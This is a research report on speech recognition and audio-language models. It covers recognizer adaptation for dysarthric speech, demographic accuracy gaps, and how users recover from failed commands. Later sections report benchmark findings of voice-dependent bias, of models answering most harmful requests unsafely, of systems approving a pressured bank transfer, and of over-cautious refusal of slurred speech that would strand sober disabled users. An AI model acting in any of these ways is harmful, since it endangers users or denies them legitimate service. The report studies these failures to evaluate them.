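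Pauses are likely to be a bigger problem in conversation than in reading. *Developing Conversational Speech Systems for Robots to Detect Speech Biomarkers of Cognition* (2025) links dementia to more frequent pauses and longer gaps before a reply. A robot that waits half a second may start answering while the person is still looking for a word. Cohn and colleagues recommend a longer wait and a clear signal that the device is listening.

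### Training a recognizer on one person's voice

Strangers often struggle to understand Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher with cerebral palsy and dysarthria, but his family and close colleagues understand him without trouble. He reasoned that software could learn his speech patterns the way they had. *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes how he adapted Whisper himself.

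He began by writing sentences in Portuguese and reading them aloud to a webcam in his office. This produced 765 recordings totaling 3 hours and 22 minutes. Since he had written the sentences, he already had the correct transcripts. He used 85% of the recordings for training and the rest to check progress.

Retraining all of Whisper on so little speech could make it memorize the recordings, so he used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small adapter. Much of a neural network consists of large grids of numbers. If *W* is one of these grids, the adapted version is

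$$W' = W + 2BA$$

where *B* is a tall, narrow grid and *A* a short, wide one. In Whisper-large-v3, *W* has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, or about 1.6 million numbers. Condado's *B* had 8 columns and his *A* had 8 rows, so together they contain only 20,480 numbers, and training changes nothing else. He added such pairs to selected grids throughout the network and ran the training up to 13 times through the recordings. He then kept the version with the lowest WER on the 15% he had set aside, usually from around the tenth pass.

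For the final test, Fernando Lobo wrote 100 sentences without seeing the training sentences, and Condado read them on a different day. The WER fell from 30.4% to 12.4% with Whisper-large-v3, and from 49.2% to 17.0% with the medium model. All the recordings came from a quiet office, and both researchers noticed that accuracy was clearly worse in noisy places. A motorized wheelchair or robot arm would add noise.

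A user who only needs a few commands may need much less than three hours of recordings, especially if the recordings are of those commands. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, the CER was 0.75% for sentences that the same speaker had also recorded for training, and 5.0% for new sentences from speakers in the training data. The test recordings came from the same sessions as the training data, though, so they don't show how well the model would work a month later.

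Speech can also change within a day. Lea and colleagues surveyed 61 people who stutter. About two thirds said their speech varied from day to day, and more than half said it varied during the day. Recording in several short sessions, including some when the user is tired, therefore makes sense. With ALS or dementia, speech may keep getting worse, so the model will need new recordings. Condado and Lobo plan to collect these during everyday use and correct the transcripts later. Their recordings cover only a few weeks, so it is unclear how often a model would need updating.

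### When pressing a button is also difficult

Alsayegh and Masood point out that for many people with motor impairments, voice is the most practical way to control a device, or the only one. But cerebral palsy, ALS, Parkinson's disease and stroke can affect both the hands and the voice. Condado has cerebral palsy, which makes his speech hard to understand and his typing slow. Stuttering, by contrast, doesn't usually affect the hands, and some people in the survey by Lea and colleagues said they would rather type even if speech recognition were perfect.

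A button can replace both the wake word and the endpointer. Condado's phone app has a single large button, which he presses once before speaking and again when he has finished, so the app won't cut him off during a long pause. Someone who can't use their hands to press a button still needs the wake-word detector, the endpointer and the recognizer all to work.

The most promising approach for such a user is a short list of commands and a recognizer trained on their voice. In 2007 work cited by Condado and Lobo, Mark Hawley and colleagues built a home-control system for people with severe dysarthria and found that small-vocabulary recognizers trained on one person could outperform general ones. The user can also choose the commands, so someone whose "stop" and "top" sound the same could halt the machine with a different word or even a distinctive sound.

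Condado and Lobo think commands such as turning on the living-room light are achievable, but they haven't tested home control yet. If a light command fails, the user has to try again. If a wheelchair or robot arm fails to respond to "stop", it can injure someone, so the user also needs a way to stop the device with a movement they can make reliably, such as turning their head.

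## Carrying out the command and recovering from failure

Most voice assistants turn a transcript into an action by looking for an intent, which is the kind of action the speaker wants, and slots, which are the details needed to carry it out. In "move the red box to the shelf", the intent is to move something, and the slots are the object ("red box") and the place ("shelf").

A common design uses one neural network to match the whole sentence to one of a fixed list of intents and to label each word as belonging to a particular slot or to none. The software then looks up the slot values among the objects and places the device has on record. If the transcript has "shell" instead of "shelf", the intent is still right, but the lookup fails.

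Newer systems often use a large language model instead. The developer gives the model a list of the device's functions, and the model writes a function call. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) gives an example in which "Set the temperature to 22" becomes `set_temp(22)`. The model can also make no call, which is useful for "don't open the door". A fixed list of intents may cover opening and closing a door but not leaving it alone, so that command can fail even with a perfect transcript.

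The strictest common score is exact match, which counts a request as understood only if the intent and every slot are correct. *Speech To Semantics* (2020) uses the reverse, an interpretation error rate that gives the share of requests with at least one mistake in meaning. Both are closer to the command success rate than the word error rate (WER) is, but a correct function call can still fail when the device tries to run it. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (2026) notes that several benchmarks check the call but not whether it completes the task.

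### Equal word error rates, unequal success

Researchers have known for decades that word accuracy is a poor guide to understanding. In a 1996 example from *Towards Understanding Spontaneous Speech*, a system transcribed "I want to go to Berlin" as "I wonder go to Berlin". It got a third of the words wrong but still got the destination and the interpretation right.

Suppose two people give a robot the same four commands, and its software ignores "please" and doesn't distinguish "a" from "the".

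| Spoken command | Speaker A's transcript | Speaker B's transcript | Result for speaker B |
|---|---|---|---|
| please lift the left arm | lift the left arm | please lift a left arm | Correct |
| please don't open the door | don't open the door | please open the door | The door opens |
| set the heater to fifteen | set a heater to fifteen | set the heater to fifty | Far too hot |
| bring me the red cup | bring me a red cup | bring me the red cap | Wrong object |

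Each speaker said 20 words, and each set of transcripts contains four errors, so both have a WER of 20%. All four of speaker A's commands succeed, but only one of speaker B's does. "Please open the door" is a normal request, so the software has no reason to ask for confirmation.

Wang and colleagues measured this effect by changing one part at a time in the transcripts of 210 requests and checking whether a language model still produced the right action. They also ran three recognizers on a larger set of recordings and counted how often an action failed after each kind of error.

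| Part of the request | Drop in correct actions after one edit | Failures after recognizers' own errors |
|---|---|---|
| Negation, such as "don't" | 25.7 points | 20 of 42 |
| Number | 21.9 points | 35 of 104 |
| Name of a person, place or product | 17.1 points | 37 of 128 |
| Words that indicate the action | 12.4 points | 23 of 87 |
| Other details | 9.5 points | 29 of 159 |
| Function word, such as "the" | 2.9 points | 19 of 201 |
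| Other words | 1.4 points | 17 of 236 |

The right-hand column is less reliable because one transcript can contain several errors. Even negation edits turned a correct action into a wrong one in only 58 of the 210 cases. When an edit caused a failure, the most common result was the right function with a wrong value, such as 32 degrees instead of 22. The speech was synthetic and the language models were small, so the exact figures may not apply to a current robot.

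In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) studied 13 men with non-standard British accents but didn't compare speaker groups. About 10% of the transcribed material was wrong, and the substitutions often affected verbs and names. Such errors matter in a command because the verb usually gives the action and a name often gives the object or place. To compare two accents fairly, a tester would need to count which words the recognizer gets wrong for each speaker, as well as how many.

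Errors have more chances to cause failure in longer tasks. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested voice agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI with simulated users. The agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. A text-based model completed 85%.

### The Sonos study

The largest study to compare speaker groups by whether a system understood their commands comes from Sonos, which makes smart speakers. In *Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset*, Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues (2024) describe 166 hours of music requests from 1,038 people in the United States, the youngest aged nine. Six groups were native speakers from different regions, and two were non-native speakers from Asia and Latin America. Everyone read from a script in a quiet place, close to the microphone.

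The researchers trained a recognizer and an interpreter on some of the speakers and tested both on 572 others. The word error rate was only 2.5%, but exact match was 89%, so about one request in nine failed. Exact match was 76% for requests to play particular music, which contain many unusual names, and 99% for short control commands such as "play louder".

Sekkat and colleagues tested one factor at a time, then checked whether another factor could explain the result. They report odds ratios, which compare odds rather than success rates. If 75% of one group's requests succeed, its odds of success are three to one. A second group with an odds ratio of 3 relative to the first has odds of nine to one, or a 90% success rate.

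| Comparison | Odds ratio for success, one factor | After adding other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Men against women | 1.05 | Disappears when region is added |
| Ages 9–16 against 17–28 | 0.85 | Remains |
| Ages 55 and over against 17–28 | 1.70 | Remains |
| Native regional groups against Asian group | About 3 | Remains, slightly smaller |
| White against African American speakers | 1.59 | Remains |

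The apparent advantage for men came from the mix of speakers. Women made 59% of the test recordings overall, but 62% of those in the Asian group and 66% of those in the Latin American group, which the system understood least well. Younger speakers did better than older ones in the two non-native groups, but older speakers did better among native speakers.

For short control commands alone, the gap between children and young adults was no longer statistically significant. This is encouraging for robots with a small set of commands. However, a 99% success rate leaves few failures to compare, and the result does not cover children under nine.

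Herron and colleagues criticize the study by Sekkat and colleagues for treating every recording as independent when each person made dozens or hundreds of them. Sekkat and colleagues found that the system understood some individuals much less well than others in the same group, perhaps because of hesitation, a slow pace or a lisp. One such person can add many failures to a group's total, so the statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are. The gap between native and Asian speakers is probably large enough to remain under a stricter analysis. The difference between white and African American speakers is less certain because it is based on only 98 people. The "Asian" group is also broad, and the researchers say they should probably have separated Indian English from the rest.

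### Meta's Fair-Speech commands

Scripts make speakers easier to compare, but they hide differences in wording. For Fair-Speech, Meta instead gave speakers broad prompts, such as how they would search for a song, and recorded about 26,500 commands in their own words. The commands cover seven subjects, including music, calls, messages and notifications (Veliche, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*). Because the wording varied, differences between groups can come from word choice as well as voice, contrary to what Ginjala and colleagues assumed.

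The most consistent finding is that the word error rate (WER) is higher for Black speakers. The top two rows below come from Veliche and colleagues and the bottom two from Ginjala and colleagues.

| Recognizer | Black speakers | White speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v2 | 9.5% | 4.0% |
| Meta's model, trained on social media videos | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.5% | 2.8% |

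Ginjala and colleagues tested nine speech recognizers. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made the fewest errors on Black speakers, but its relative gap between Black and white speakers was among the largest because it made so few errors on white speakers. A developer who chose Whisper-large-v3 for its smaller gap would give both groups a device that misrecognizes more of their speech.

The small gap for Meta's own model may be misleading. When Veliche and colleagues allowed for differences between individual speakers, they estimated that Black speakers' error rate was about twice that of white speakers. The raw gap could be smaller if a few white speakers with very high error rates raised their group's average.

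Later work has made other explanations for the gap between Black and white speakers less likely. That gap remained in the matched comparisons by Herron and colleagues, unlike the age and gender gaps. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) tested pruned versions of Whisper and found that Black speakers had the highest word error rate at every model size and pruning level, including no pruning.

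Fair-Speech includes transcripts but not the intended actions, so these studies can't show how many of the errors would have made a command fail. Labeling the existing recordings with intents and slots would be an easy way to find out.

### What happens after a failure

If a device rejects a command, it may stay silent or ask the person to repeat it. If it acts on a command it has misunderstood, the person has to notice the mistake, undo it and start again.

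*Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants* (2024) reports on 15 Alexa speakers placed in older adults' homes for four weeks, each with a separate recorder that also captured commands Alexa missed. About a quarter of the 2,552 exchanges (632) failed. In 406 of these failures, Alexa had captured the speech accurately but failed afterwards. Alexa transcribed the speech wrongly in only 40, and didn't register the request in another 69.

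Many of the failures happened when participants tried to stop something. They had trouble silencing a ringing reminder 69 times, often because they said "Thank you" or "I got it" instead of "Stop". One woman told Alexa twice that she had taken her medicine, then tried "Cancel medicine". The reminder stopped only on her fourth attempt, when she said "Cancel the alert".

The study's counts imply that about 84% of first attempts succeeded, compared with 36% of retries. Counting each chain of failed attempts as one problem, participants had 346 problems and didn't retry in 108 of them. The first retry solved 107 of the remaining 238 (45%), the second solved 26 of 88 (30%) and the third 15 of 44 (34%). Some requests were for things Alexa couldn't do, so repeating them wouldn't have helped. Participants also got no better at recovering over the four weeks. The low success rate of retries is a serious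 problem for any machine that relies on people repeating "stop".

Alexa started the recovery itself in only 29 of the 632 failures, usually by asking for missing information. Those attempts worked more often, though this may be because unfinished requests are easier to repair.

A more precise question can save the speaker some effort. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a system that asks about the unclear part of a sentence, for example "What did you say before 'so we'?" The speaker can also start the correction. In *User-Initiated Repetition-Based Recovery in Multi-Utterance Dialogue Systems*, Nguyen, Renkens and colleagues (2021) built a system at Apple that lets the user repeat only the misheard words and inserts them into the original request. If the system misheard "fifteen" as "fifty" when setting a heater, the user could just say "fifteen".

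Both methods depend on the recognizer getting the correction right. In two of the examples in *Ask, Don't Guess*, the recognizer also misrecognized the reply. The people who most often need to correct a machine may also have the most trouble doing so. *You don't understand me!* (2024) studied conversations between a robot and learners of Swedish. The system often got certain words wrong for learners but not for native speakers. These included *förstår* (understand) and *repetera* (repeat), which learners used to say that they were lost.

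### Changing the way one speaks

Many people change their speech when a command fails. In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 speakers of underrepresented dialects in Atlanta, Miami Beach and Tucson and on the Gulf Coast. Most were Black, Hispanic or Native American.

| Response to a failure | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Repeat the command | 82.8% |
| Speak louder | 72.9% |
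| Slow down | 71.3% |
| Enunciate more | 66.7% |
| Change the words | 59.7% |
| Stop using the technology | 49.8% |
| Imitate the assistant's way of speaking | 26.5% |
| Ask another person to do it | 21.9% |

The figures for speaking louder, slowing down, enunciating and changing words exclude Atlanta, where the survey asked a broader question. There, 58.1% said they changed their speech or code-switched (switched between ways of speaking to suit the situation). A Gulf Coast participant said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." In *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, 28 of 30 African American participants said they modified their dialect for voice technology. The studies recruited volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for everyone who speaks these dialects.

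It is still unclear how much these changes help. Liang and Wassink collected people's accounts rather than recordings of failed commands and retries. One participant said that speaking slowly and deliberately had worked but felt awkward. Mojarad and Tang found higher accuracy for fully pronounced consonants, which suggests that saying "left" instead of "lef'" could help. But pausing between words may trigger the endpointer too soon. A direct test would record a person's failed command and retry, run both through the same recognizer and measure whether the retry produced the right action.

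Some disabled speakers are less able to adapt their speech. *Design Recommendations Based on Speech Analysis for Disability-Friendly Interfaces* (2023) studied seven people using voice commands to control a home. Because of their speech disorders, some already spoke slowly, broke words into syllables and paused between words, so advising them to slow down would not help. Even so, five of the seven preferred speech to touch.

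People tend to stick with a command that works. *VoiceAlign* (2026) observed that after an error, people editing text by voice used an undo command, switched modes or spelled out the word, then kept using whatever had worked, even if it was slower. An update that changes which phrases a device accepts could therefore be hardest on the people who had the most trouble finding one that worked.

### Giving up or finding someone else

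In Tucson, where most participants were Native American, 80% chose the answer "stop using the technology", compared with 36% on the Gulf Coast. Liang and Wassink interpret this answer as complete abandonment, but many of the people who chose it had probably given up on a particular task or product, since all participants said they used voice technology regularly.

Children may give up sooner than adults. In *Calling for Backup*, Parreira, Rocha and colleagues (2026) tested 59 children aged 8 to 10 at schools in Portugal. Each child sat alone with a small robot called Simon, which a hidden operator controlled. At the end of the session, Simon asked the child to tell it to call the researcher. It answered the first three requests with "Sorry I do not understand", whatever the child said, and agreed to the fourth.

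The researchers could analyze the reactions of 50 children to the robot's failures. Many repeated or simplified the request, spoke more slowly or took a more demanding tone, and some added "please". By the third failure, confusion had given way to frustration, and the children took longer to respond. Some ignored the robot, stood up or looked for the researcher, and a few never completed all three rounds. Only 15 children kept trying after every failure, though this was the most common pattern.

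An earlier study put adults through the same three failures. Most adults who gave up did so after the third, while some children in this experiment turned away after the first. However, the task encouraged this, because the children wanted the researcher to come back and looking for the researcher was a sensible shortcut. The failures were also staged and unrelated to the children's voices, so the experiment shows how children react to being misunderstood but doesn't measure how often it happens.

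The children rated Simon about as highly after the failures as before, so a satisfaction survey could miss the problem. Researchers could also miss it in a usage log if they take silence after an error to mean that the child no longer needs help. Parreira and colleagues recommend that robots recognize when a child is looking for an adult and help to call one.

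## Speech models that respond to the voice as well as the words

Unlike a conventional assistant, an audio-language model can give two people different answers to the same words. Its audio encoder converts the recording into a sequence of vectors. The language model then uses these vectors and any written instructions to calculate the probability of each possible next word in its answer. The vectors mix the pitch, accent and roughness of the voice with the speech sounds, so they change when a different person says the same sentence, and the probabilities can change as a result.

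Jiacheng Pang and colleagues found that encoders lose a lot of vocal detail in their deeper layers, and that the language model then doesn't use even the detail that remains (cited in Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026, *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*). Any small influence the voice still has can change an answer, though. If "yes" and "no" are almost equally likely as the first word, a slight change in their probabilities is enough to switch them, and the rest of the answer follows from that word.

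A difference between the answers two speakers get doesn't prove bias, because one person who says the same sentence twice can also get two different answers.

### Same words, different voices

To test for unequal treatment, researchers give a model the same requests in different voices. They compare the answers request by request because some requests are much harder than others. A model may give everyone good instructions for boiling an egg and poor instructions for hanging a heavy mirror. If one group asked about mirrors more often, comparing the answers each group received overall would make the model seem biased against that group.

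Pairing doesn't rule out recognition errors, so testers also ask the model to transcribe the recordings. Some studies clone voices with software to keep the words and recording conditions identical, while others use recordings of people, which vary more naturally. (The section on choosing speakers covers the limits of synthetic voices.)

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* adds a way to find the source of differences in a model's responses. Its benchmark, BASIS-Bench, gives a model the same material in four forms: the recording alone, the recording with a written label for the speaker's age or gender, the transcript alone, and the transcript with the label. If a skewed answer also appears with the transcript alone, the voice can't be its cause.

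Most of the eight models in that study were about equally accurate across groups of speakers when transcribing speech or answering spoken questions. DeSTA2.5-Audio lost the most accuracy on accented speech. When the models had to choose between a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation of what someone had said, they tended to choose the stereotyped one for women and older people.

Much of that tendency remained when the researchers replaced the speech with its transcript. With only the transcript, some models slightly favored continuations that are stereotypical for women and counter-stereotypical for men. A model that picks the same continuation whoever is speaking would produce this pattern, so it is a bias in the language model rather than a reaction to the voice. Adding a written label made the stereotyping stronger.

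### Less helpful answers

*The Voice Behind the Words* tested whether people get equally good advice however they speak. The researchers cloned one male and one female voice for each of six English accents and had all twelve voices ask the same 40 questions, with and without hesitations. Three audio-language models gave a total of 2,880 answers. Gemini 3 Flash then rated each answer from 1 to 5 without information about the voice.

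Two of the models, Qwen3-Omni and OmniVinci, transcribed every accent with a word error rate (WER) between 5.8% and 9.1%. Both transcribed the Eastern European accent most accurately, but across all three models, the Eastern European woman's voice got the least helpful answers, with an average score of 3.15 compared with 3.62 for the Southern British woman's. Answers to the Eastern European man's voice scored 0.38 points higher than answers to the woman's, a gap at least twice as large as for any other accent.

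Whether accent had a statistically significant effect depended on the method. It had no significant overall effect on the 1-to-5 ratings, where many answers scored a 3. When Gemini compared answers to the same question directly, the answers to Eastern European voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192, a significant difference. Eighteen people also picked the best and worst of four answers in repeated rounds, and they ranked answers to the Eastern European and Chinese accents significantly below answers to the American one. The researchers fitted a model to these choices and estimated that people would prefer the answer given to the Eastern European speaker over the one given to the American about 36% of the time. Answers to Indian English ranked highest, so native speakers did not always get the best answers.

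The weaker answers were mostly vague rather than rude. Low-rated answers had a median length of 269 characters, compared with 517 for high-rated ones, and in 88% of direct comparisons Gemini rated the two answers equally respectful. A user would have trouble noticing this bias, because a short, polite answer seems normal to anyone who hasn't read the longer one.

Recognition errors may explain part of the result. The widest accent gap in any model was 0.59 points, between Southern British and Eastern European voices in LFM2-Audio. That model's word error rate was 15% for the British voices and 57% for the Eastern European ones, partly because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. Qwen3-Omni had a gap of 0.14 points between the accents it handled best and worst, and it produced four of the 879 low-rated answers.

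The study also used only one man and one woman per accent, so although some of these twelve voices got better answers than others, it can't establish that Eastern European women in general get worse ones.

A voice can affect a model's answer even if the model can't correctly describe the voice. When asked to name the accent, the models were right 19% of the time, barely better than guessing, and labeled 95% of the voices as American, so this question alone would not have revealed the problem.

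### Assumptions about the speaker

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of people to test 12 models for assumptions based on a speaker's gender or accent. The gender recordings came from 91 actors who each performed the same 12 sentences with different emotions. The accent recordings came from 406 people, with six first languages among them, who read the same paragraph. The models had to suggest hobbies, write a story about an imaginary person, profile a customer in a luxury shop, cast an actor or assess a job candidate.

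A second model extracted details such as the occupation or hobby from each answer. For two groups, the bias score reduces to

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|P_{\text{women}}(v) - P_{\text{men}}(v)\right|$$

where *v* runs over the possible details. Suppose a model suggests cooking to 30% of women and 10% of men, hiking to 10% of women and 30% of men, and everything else equally often. The score is 20, which means that 20% of one group's suggestions would have to change to match the other's. The table gives the average across the 12 models.

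| Task | Score by gender | Score by first language |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Write a story | 12.1 | 9.9 |
| Profile a customer | 10.6 | 11.7 |
| Cast an actor | 6.1 | 8.3 |
| Assess a job candidate | 1.9 | 2.3 |

The highest single score was 46, for the hobbies that DeSTA2.5-Audio suggested to men and women. By Lin and colleagues' formula, that score means just over half of the two groups' suggestions overlap, although they write that suggestions barely overlap at that level. The model more often suggested cooking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men.

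To test whether the differences could be due to chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the group labels among speakers and recalculated the scores. They kept all of a speaker's clips under the same label because clips from one person resemble each other. This avoids the weakness that Herron and colleagues criticized in the Sonos study. Every model had several significant differences, but a high score was not always significant. For hobbies by first language, one model's score of 16.4 was not significant, while another's score of 5.6 was.

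These differences are probably larger than they would be in an ordinary conversation. In the hobby task, the model is instructed to use "the implicit context from the audio", but the recording is an unrelated sentence, so the model has little information besides the voice. Someone who asks a home robot for a half-hour indoor activity gives it much better information. Almost all the models were also small, with two to eight billion parameters.

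The low scores for job candidates don't prove fairness either. Most models called nearly everyone moderately competent and suggested average pay. A model that gives everyone the same answer will score close to zero, even if it would treat people unequally in a more detailed assessment.

### Compliance and refusal

A robot affects people more directly when it refuses one person's request and accepts the same request from another than when it suggests different hobbies to them. However, the evidence that refusals differ between speakers is weaker. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, no model scored above 6.6 for differences in refusal on any task.

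In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran a closely controlled test of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B as an assistant in smart glasses. Five synthetic voices each made the same 290 harmful requests, and each request came with a short video from the wearer's point of view. An answer counted as unsafe if the model neither refused nor offered a warning or safe alternative. Three to five failures per voice had unrelated causes but also counted as unsafe.

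| Voice | Unsafe answers, all 290 requests | Unsafe answers, 72 requests that could harm the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Girl | 70.3% | 80.6% |
| Boy | 69.3% | 80.6% |
| First woman | 68.3% | 79.2% |
| Second woman | 72.1% | 79.2% |
| Man | 72.1% | 80.6% |

The two women's voices differ by 3.8 points, as much as any other pair. The man's voice got more unsafe answers than the first woman's but about as many as the second's, so if the study had included only the first woman, a reader might have blamed gender for the difference.

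A paired test uses only the requests on which two voices get different outcomes. The *p*-value for the man and the first woman, 0.035, implies 23 such requests. Only the man got an unsafe answer on 17 of them, and only the woman did on 6. A *p*-value of 0.035 would normally count as significant, but five voices make ten pairs, and it is unsurprising to get one such result by chance in ten comparisons. After correcting for this, Han and colleagues found no significant difference between any two voices.

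The model gave the children's voices no extra protection. The difference between 80.6% and 79.2% in the last column comes from a single request. The test does not rule out a modest effect, since the boy's true rate could be up to 6.6 points below the man's. Even then, most of the answers would be unsafe. The test also covers only one fairly small model.

Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages*, instead used real voices. For their dataset, RedVox, 52 researchers recorded harmful or stereotyped requests in five languages. Six of the eight models responded significantly worse to non-native than to native speakers of English. The effect was negligible for three of the six, small for two and medium for one, GPT-realtime-2.

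The effect size for GPT-realtime-2 was 0.346. In random pairs of responses, one to a non-native speaker and one to a native speaker, the non-native speaker's would be worse 34.6 percentage points more often than it would be better. A worse response wasn't necessarily unsafe, because the scale ranked a harmless answer to a misunderstood request below an informed refusal. GPT-realtime-2 gave non-native speakers more of these accidentally safe answers, so Savoldi and colleagues suspect that it had trouble understanding these speakers.

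The 18 English speakers divided 531 requests among themselves, so they didn't all say the same words, and some may have recorded requests that were harder to refuse. The statistical test also compared individual responses, although each person recorded about 30 requests, so the six significant results are less certain than they look. Only two models showed a significant difference between men and women, one in each direction.

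Language had a clearer effect than accent or gender. Across all models, 5.1% of responses to English requests were unsafe, compared with 10.0% for those in the other four languages. A household robot could respond less safely when its owner switches from English to Spanish.

### Cues that call for caution

It is sometimes right to respond differently to different voices, although this report has so far treated such differences as a problem. For example, a robot should fetch a kitchen knife for an adult but not for a child.

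*VoxSafeBench* tests whether models make such distinctions. Its requests, such as how to drill holes in a wall, are safe for a sober adult in a quiet room. The researchers generated the same requests in a child's voice or, for tasks that need a clear head, such as starting a car, in slurred speech. They told every model in advance that the right answer might depend on the voice. A response passed if it mentioned the vocal cue and either added a warning or declined to answer.

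They also asked the models directly whether the cue was present and repeated the requests with the cue written out, for example "The speaker is a child".

| Model and cue | Identified the cue when asked | Passed with audio only | Passed with the cue in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, child | 83.1% | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, slurred speech | 92.5% | 76.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni (reasoning version), child | 92.0% | 18.5% | 58.0% |
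| Qwen3-Omni (reasoning version), slurred speech | 81.6% | 25.9% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o-Audio, child | 57.5% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o-Audio, slurred speech | 92.8% | 2.7% | Not tested |

Gemini 3 Pro usually recognized a child's voice, and it usually gave a suitable answer when told in writing that the speaker was a child. When it had only the audio, more than half of its answers failed to take the speaker's age into account. A better audio encoder alone probably wouldn't fix this, because the model can already get that information from the voice. One proposed solution is to train on examples in which the correct response depends on the speaker.

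Some weaker models had trouble recognizing the cue. Kimi-Audio, for example, identified a child's voice only 1.3% of the time. Anger was a different problem, because even when Gemini 3 Pro was told in writing that the speaker was agitated, it took this into account in only 32% of its answers. It seems not to treat anger as a reason for caution.

The child and slurred voices were synthetic, and the researchers didn't repeat those tests with recordings of real people. They had also discarded any clip on which Whisper's word error rate exceeded 5%, so the slurred voices were much clearer than the speech of many people with dysarthria. Real speakers could be harder for the models to understand.

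Bartelds and colleagues found a similar gap in four live voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In one scenario, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back after a dropped call. The caller, a synthetic voice controlled by another model, cried while insisting that everything was fine. All four systems ended the call in all five runs, just as they did when the caller was calm. In another scenario, a frightened customer authorized an $8,400 bank transfer, and the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs.

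Three of the four systems could usually distinguish the emotional clips from the neutral versions when asked. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus labeled the speaker distressed, frightened or sarcastic in all 20 runs with each emotional clip and in none with the neutral versions, but it made the same decisions as the other systems.

Instructions helped with the transfer but did little for the emergency call. When told not to act on the words alone if the customer sounded pressured, the systems referred the frightened customer's transfer to other staff in 15 of 20 runs. With a comparable instruction for the dispatcher, they kept only one of 20 calls open, although they mentioned the caller's distress more often. With a milder instruction to pay attention to how the customer sounded, GPT Realtime 2 referred three of five frightened customers and three of five calm ones. It had become more cautious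 with everyone, which a test without calm customers would not have shown.

### When different treatment is justified

The two benchmarks differ on when a model should adapt to a speaker's voice. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* accepts adaptation to a speaker's age or gender only if someone asks for it, while *VoxSafeBench* expects caution without being asked. Each rule makes sense for the cases its researchers had in mind. People don't need a robot to guess their hobbies from their voice, but a six-year-old asking how to use a power drill needs safer instructions and probably won't request them.

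Whether a model should respond to a voice depends on what the voice is evidence of. A child's voice is reasonable evidence that the speaker can't safely use a drill alone, but an Eastern European accent is no reason to give vaguer advice. If two applicants describe identical qualifications, their voices are no reason to prefer one of them. Yet in another *VoxSafeBench* test, which played the same statement in two voices and asked who was better suited to a job or role, models almost always picked someone. The wording pushed them to choose, but adding a neutral option raised the average share of fair answers only from 2.8% to 14.3%. So models that overlook a child's voice in safety questions can still favor one adult's voice over another without good reason.

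Slurred speech is harder to judge because a drunk person and a sober person with dysarthria may sound similar. *VoxSafeBench* treats slurring as a sign of impaired capacity and says the model should hold back, which is sensible if the speaker is drunk. Suppose a car receives slurred requests to start from 10 drunk people and 30 sober people with dysarthria. If it refuses 90% of the requests from each group, it stops nine drunk drivers and 27 sober ones. The sober drivers would probably be refused again the next day, and they may depend on voice control because other controls are hard for them to use.

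A benchmark that rewards caution toward slurred speech can detect this harm only if it also includes speakers with dysarthria whose requests should get the ordinary response. Similarly, the recognition rates in the table come from children's voices, so they don't show how often a model would mistake an adult for a child. That mistake may be common when an adult uses simple language. When Bartelds and colleagues had four older-sounding adult voices read lines written for a small child, GPT Realtime 2 estimated a child's age in all 40 runs.

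How much evidence a system needs about a speaker should depend on how it will use that evidence. If it asks "Is there an adult with you?" before explaining how to use a drill, an adult loses a few seconds. Refusing to move a wheelchair because its user sounds drunk could leave a disabled person stranded. A system rarely has reason to consider the voice when a command makes a machine safer, such as turning off a heater.

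A written profile could replace some of the guesswork. If a parent records in the settings that a user is a child, the model gets that cue in writing, the form that raised Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate from 39.5% to 85.0%. The device would still have to identify which household member is speaking, and BASIS-Bench found that written labels also increase stereotyping. It would therefore be safer to supply the child's age only when a request involves something hazardous, not when the child asks for a story or a song.

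## Robots that act on speech

A robot with a vision-language-action model (VLA) can act on a transcript of speech or on the encoded speech itself. Developers still build new robots that use transcripts. The robot in *Pixel* (November 2026) uses a 600-million-parameter version of NVIDIA's Parakeet recognizer and treats the recognized text like a typed instruction. *RoboManipBaselines* (2025) adds a language model that picks the closest match from a fixed list of instructions. This can correct "shell" to "shelf" in "put the cup on the shell", but it could also turn a passing remark into a command.

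### What each design gains

Nan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Late Breaking Results*, timed both designs on the same high-end graphics processor. Their pipeline used Whisper-large-v3 to transcribe speech and passed the text to π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. It took 324 milliseconds to start the first movement, and transcription took about two thirds of that time. Their own model, Speech-π0.5, feeds encoded speech into π0.5 and took 109 milliseconds.

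These times exclude the system's wait to detect that the speaker has finished. In the study of people who stutter, Apple's standard endpointer had a median wait of 0.45 seconds. With that added, the robot would start after 0.77 seconds with the pipeline and 0.56 seconds with the direct model, so the direct model's advantage would shrink from three times as fast to 28% sooner. With the 3.1-second wait that suited people with a severe stutter, the difference would hardly be noticeable.

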